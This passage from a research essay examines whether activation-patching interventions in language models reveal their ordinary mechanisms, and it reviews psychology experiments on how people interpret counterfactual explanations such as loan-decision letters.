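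These results establish that the second step of the objection *can* hold in a real language model. It is harder to say how often it holds in unmodified models. In those models, at most 0.8% of successful patches by standard methods depended heavily on abnormal activity in later units. The exception was a search that Liu and Chen barred from using the direction that normally works and the main directions in which activations vary, where about 30% of the few successes on verbs in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. But the same measure had detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every unit stayed in its natural range. The low rate for standard methods is therefore evidence against hidden pathways that rely on abnormal activity, but not against those that keep every unit in its natural range.

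A planted unit that is inactive on the benchmark might still be active in ordinary use, such as when the model processes a novel or computer code. If so, the patch would have exposed something the model does elsewhere, but this would still be the wrong explanation for the benchmark prompts.

### Staying closer to natural runs

Several remedies use natural runs to limit which internal states a patch may create. They bring intervention closer to the probabilistic reading, which covers only states that occur when the antecedent holds.

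One remedy is to penalise departures from natural activations during the search for a direction. When a patch is meant to make the network represent certain values of an algorithm's variables, Grant and colleagues average the natural activations that have those values and penalise the patched activation for its distance from the average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without making the patches less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, a search that used only the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. The directions it found also worked better on classes left out of the search. But the penalty reduces harmless and harmful departures alike, and Grant and colleagues don't claim that it rules out hidden pathways.

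Liu and Chen penalise unnatural activity in later layers instead. In GPT-2, on the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on abnormal planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they also barred the search from the genuine direction, the search succeeded less often, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways. They haven't tried the penalty on the larger models.

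A strict version would allow only states that some input produces. This rules out hidden pathways that no input activates, but it also rules out changing one unit without changing the others that always vary with it. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, $h_1$ equals $h_3$ for every input, so under this rule we could never learn which of them the output depends on.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, draws replacement activations from natural runs. The researcher first states a hypothesis about which features of the input each part of the network responds to, then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

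Liu and Chen describe this as a way of keeping tests on-distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among the methods that deliberately create unnatural states. The toy network shows how both can be right. Suppose the hypothesis is that $h_3$ carries the signal and $h_1$ doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces $h_1$ with its value from a random run, so the new value is natural for that unit. But this can pair $h_3 = 1$ with $h_1 = 5$, a combination no input produces. The output stays at 1, so the hypothesis passes, while the opposite hypothesis would fail. Since $h_2$ is 0 in every run, scrubbing can't reveal that the output would respond to a change in $h_2$. Scrubbing also evaluates a hypothesis by average performance over many random replacements, so it doesn't show what a particular change would have done on a particular run.

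Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity allows artificial states but requires researchers to specify the population over which they average. The reported quantity is

$$\theta=E_{X\sim\mathcal D,\;I\sim\Pi}\bigl[Y(X,I)\bigr]$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. The method then puts a confidence interval around $\theta$ that stays valid even if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Researchers can also look for failures by testing some interventions more often, provided that they reweight the results to match $\Pi$.

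The choice of $\Pi$ can matter more than the choice of explanation. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then compared the simplified network with the original under matching interventions. Each intervention replaced the values of some of the kept units with their values from another image.

| How the simplified network was made | Agreement, each unit swapped with probability 0.1 | Agreement, probability 0.5 |
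|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units using fitted formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A claim of 99% agreement is therefore true for mild swaps but badly wrong for severe ones. In GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John, Asiaee restored the activations of selected attention heads, the components that move information between words. Restoring three heads recovered 96.4% of the correct behaviour on average, and restoring thirteen recovered 97.2%. These averages apply to the stated prompts and patches, and they can hide rare failures. Asiaee also says that the method can't show whether the chosen score captures the mechanism. If $\Pi$ consists mostly of unnatural states, a narrow interval doesn't show that the result holds in ordinary use.

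### What only an artificial state can show

Defenders of unrestricted intervention can reply that a mechanism is how a component responds to every setting, including those that never arise. The toy network's output rule is $2h_2+h_3$, and the coefficient 2 is part of that rule even though $h_2$ is always 0.

Unrestricted intervention can also distinguish a cause from a correlate, as it did in the loan networks. In the toy network, the input feeds both $h_1$ and $h_3$, and conditioning on either unit being 5 makes the output certain to be 5. When $x=1$, setting $h_1$ to 5 leaves the output at 1, while setting $h_3$ to 5 changes it to 5. Both patches create states that no input produces. Makelov and colleagues rely on the same kind of intervention when they call $h_1$ disconnected and $h_2$ dormant.

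The problem also arises in large models. Makelov and colleagues based some of their conclusions on how natural activations were distributed along each direction. Wu and colleagues reply that such patterns can't support strong causal claims. They cite earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which units that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect on tasks that used it.

This defence answers anyone who wants to replace intervention with conditioning, but it does not answer the third step of the objection. In the toy network, "If this direction had taken its value from the other run, the output would have been 5" is true of both $h_3$ and the misleading direction. Concluding that the network ordinarily uses a direction also requires evidence that the patch worked through computations that occur in natural runs.

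Hidden-Pathway Contribution provides some of that evidence by testing whether the answer still changes when the same patch is applied but the later units are kept within the ranges seen in natural runs. The test requires a second artificial intervention because natural runs can supply only the ranges. If the change disappears, the original patch is poor evidence of how the model normally decides.

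## How people understand counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation can be true in the sense its author intended but false in the sense its hearer understands. For example, a lender may truthfully tell an applicant how much more income on the form would have got her approved. She may conclude that earning that much more would be enough, but she may be wrong if her spending rises with her income.

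Developers of explanation methods have seldom run experiments to find out how often such misunderstandings happen. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation included any test with users. Psychologists have spent longer studying how people understand counterfactuals in general.

### What moves people between intervening and backtracking

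Many of these experiments use a device with the same structure as the firing squad. Component A makes B and C operate, and either B or C is enough to make D operate. All four are operating, and participants judge whether D would have operated if B had not. Someone who intervenes on B answers yes, and someone who backtracks answers no.

Early results conflicted. In 2005, the psychologists Sloman and Lagnado found that 80% of participants said D would still have occurred, and 79% said the same of A, as Pearl's interventional procedure predicts. In 2010, Lance Rips found that people's answers about causes depended on how common those causes were, how they combined and how reliably they worked. Pearl's procedure can't explain this, because it never changes the causes of the antecedent. Rips and Brian Edwards later found that almost everyone backtracked when asked what would have happened if B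 "had not operated". People backtracked less when the causal links were unreliable or when the wording was "had failed", which suggests a fault in B itself.

Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013), in *Back on track*, suspected that the order of the questions explained part of the conflict. Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about the effect, D, before the cause, A. Rips and Edwards's participants chose their own order and tended to start with A. Gerstenberg and colleagues first repeated the Rips and Edwards study with 40 people, and the average answers to its 72 questions correlated at 0.92 with the original averages. They then gave 320 new people one device each and fixed the order of the questions. Some devices needed both B and C to make D operate, and some started with nothing operating.

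| Order of questions | All answers fit backtracking | All answers fit intervening | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first (A, C, D) | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| Effect first (D, C, A) | 15 | 68 | 77 |

When participants were asked about the effect first, the number of consistent backtrackers fell by more than half. But about half the participants in each group gave a set of answers that neither theory predicts. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people work through the device one piece at a time and repair inconsistencies as they meet them. For example, someone who has said that D would have operated must assume that C was operating. When they get to A, they have to suppose either that B broke down or that C started by itself.

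*Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026) presents a computational model of counterfactual reasoning and compares several versions with existing data. The version that fits best both backtracks and produces order effects. Le and Ganea likewise found that adults tend to use inconsistent strategies when they answer backtracking questions. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann (2012) suggest that people's reasoning also depends on whether they feel the imagined state needs explaining. On their account, people revise the causes of that state when it would otherwise be surprising.

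### How much of the actual case people keep

Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, varied the wording of counterfactual questions. Participants read about hormones in laboratory mice. In one task, hormone A causes B, B causes C, and a particular mouse has all three. Some questions asked what would be true if one had *observed* B to be absent, and others if the mouse had been raised on a special food that prevents B. People were more likely to say A would still be present when the food had removed B. The same 64 people answered both versions, so the difference came from the wording.

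Lucas and Kemp started with 111 participants and kept these 64, excluding anyone who got any of nine check questions wrong, such as whether A would be present if A were present. The results therefore come from unusually careful readers.

Lucas and Kemp's model, which sometimes redraws background values, backtracks under "observed" and intervenes under "prevented". It fitted their data best when the probability of keeping a background value was 0.53. With that setting, an observed high income gives Ana the same 0.79 chance of approval as before. If somebody had set her income, her chance would also be 0.79 in structure A, but only 0.22 in structure B, where Pearl's procedure gives 0. The model gives a higher chance than Pearl's procedure because it allows her occupation to have been different too, even though a raise would not have changed it.

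People seem to reason in a similar way, even though it looks like a mistake. In another task, two unrelated hormones were each present in about 10% of mice, and this mouse had both. People estimated the probability that the mouse would still have had one hormone if the special food had prevented the other, and their average answer was 0.72. Pearl's procedure gives 1, and ignoring what was known about this mouse would give 0.1. With the "observed" wording, the average was 0.53. The model doesn't predict this difference between the two wordings. Lucas and Kemp suggest that some participants imagined a hidden common cause.

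Rips had proposed a different model, in which people consider only imagined cases that differ from the actual one no more than necessary. Lucas and Kemp tested it with two hormones, A and B, either of which always produces C. Almost all mice have both A and B, but one mouse has none of the three. Under Rips's model, if C had been present in this mouse, only one of A and B would have been present too, so each has a probability of 0.5. People judged each more likely than not to have been present. The model fits some of the other results fairly well, but only if we assume that participants were mostly guessing.

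The finding is relevant to searches for the nearest input because they also look for the smallest change. If either high income or high savings is enough for approval, people who know that the two usually go together may imagine an approved Ana with both.

In another task, participants considered a mouse that had hormone A but not hormone C, although in about 90% of mice C is present exactly when A is. They judged the probability that C would have been present if A had been absent. The general rate implies 0.1, but people answered 0.59, so they seem to have carried over whatever made this mouse unusual. They gave a similar answer, 0.67, when the story named a third hormone as the reason for the exception. Readers may therefore assume that a language model's random draws would have stayed the same under another prompt, although Beckers holds that a language model has no hidden factors behind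 its draws to carry over.

### From the model's prediction to the world

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people mistake a claim about a model for a claim about the world. Participants advised a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. One group of 30 was told nothing about AI. A second group of 31 was told that an AI system had predicted that Tom earns less than £30,000. A third group of 32 was also given a counterfactual explanation for each of nine features. One explanation was that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse apartment. The other features included an advanced degree, an office plant and expensive haircuts.

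For each feature, everyone then rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with that feature to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of raising his salary. The explanations made people more willing to recommend the change, compared with both other groups. But they did not significantly raise expectations of higher earnings beyond the effect of hearing the prediction alone, so people didn't just come to see the features as better predictors of salary. The increase in recommendations came from seven of the features. Most people already considered the other two, degree and employment sector, worth changing.

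This result is striking because every explanation said explicitly that the *AI system* would have predicted something else. Renting a penthouse might well change a prediction of Tom's salary, but it would not change what he earns.

Tešić and Hahn report a small effect size of 0.03, which means that group membership accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Their tests appear to treat each person's nine ratings as independent, because the standard formula gives 0.03 for a sample of 837 ratings but 0.28 for a sample of 93 people. Since one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, the reported significance levels probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

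A second experiment with 271 people found the effect again, at about the same size by that formula. Half the participants read a warning. For those who saw explanations, it said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary need not cause it, and that the explanations concern these correlations. The warning significantly reduced willingness to recommend the changes. With the warning, Tešić and Hahn detected no difference between people who saw explanations and people who saw only the prediction.

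Some of this may reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted. Mentioning an office plant in an explanation hints that plants matter, and adding a warning hints that they don't. But a lender's letter gives similar hints, so the result is still relevant to real explanations. A counterfactual explanation does report a causal fact about the model, so the warning would be clearer if it said that the explanation concerns the prediction and that changing the feature might not change the salary.

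### Satisfaction and accuracy

Warren and colleagues compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that determines whether someone has drunk too much to drive, based on units of alcohol, weight, gender, drinking time and whether the stomach was full. For example, a counterfactual explanation was that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4, while the causal version was that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group was told only that he was over the limit. Participants predicted the app's result for 40 people, seeing the answer and an explanation after each one, and then for 40 more without feedback.

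| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Only the counterfactual and control groups differed significantly in accuracy. Warren and colleagues report a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, although the averages and standard deviations they give imply nearly 0.6. People who saw counterfactual explanations were not significantly more accurate than people who saw causal ones, but they were more satisfied, by 0.76 standard deviations, and more trusting, by 0.88.

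This gap does not show that counterfactual explanations create a false sense of understanding. Neither their satisfaction score nor their trust score was significantly above the control group's, and part of the gap comes from the low scores for causal explanations. Satisfaction and trust also differ from feeling that one understands. Warren and colleagues describe a clearer case from earlier research on an app that advises on insulin doses. Users who saw contrastive rules reported a better understanding of the app than users without explanations did, but they predicted its advice no more accurately. They also tended to follow that advice when it was wrong.

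The driving task can't show which reading its participants adopted. Drinking less lowers a person's blood alcohol, so someone who mistook a claim about the app for a claim about the body would usually still predict the app's verdict correctly. The two claims differ for gender, because a woman in the data might well have weighed more if she had been a man, but the explanations changed only her gender and kept her weight the same.

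### Does the hearer's reading settle the meaning?

These findings might seem to support a simple rule, that an explanation means what a competent hearer takes it to mean. The bank writes to an applicant in ordinary English so that she can use the explanation. If most people take "if your income had been higher" to mean actually earning more, a bank that meant only a higher figure on the form chose the wrong words. It shouldn't be able to defend a misleading letter by pointing to a technical definition she has never seen.

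This is persuasive about the bank's responsibility, but it doesn't supply a single meaning. Gerstenberg and colleagues' participants read the same antecedent and answered differently depending on which question came first, though neither group was less competent. If the earlier questions count as context that helps fix meaning, the same letter could mean one thing to an applicant who has just been thinking about changing jobs and another to one who hasn't, and a regulator couldn't assess the letter from its text alone.

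The rule also needs to specify what makes a hearer competent. Tešić and Hahn's explanations mentioned the AI system's prediction, so a careful reader could see that they implied nothing about Tom's salary. If competence requires noticing this, many actual hearers are not competent, and surveys of their beliefs do not establish the meaning. If it doesn't, a common mistake becomes part of the sentence's meaning, and the explanation about the penthouse is false even though it describes the model correctly.

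How applicants understand "had your income been high" also doesn't determine whether a raise would get Ana approved. If structure B is correct, it wouldn't, even if every applicant takes the phrase to mean a better-paid occupation. But a survey with that result would give the lender a reason to write "a raise in your present job" when it means a raise. If the lender means only a change to the income on the form, it can write that the model would still have refused her with a high income and the same savings. It could check the wording by asking a few applicants what they think happens to their savings in the imagined case.
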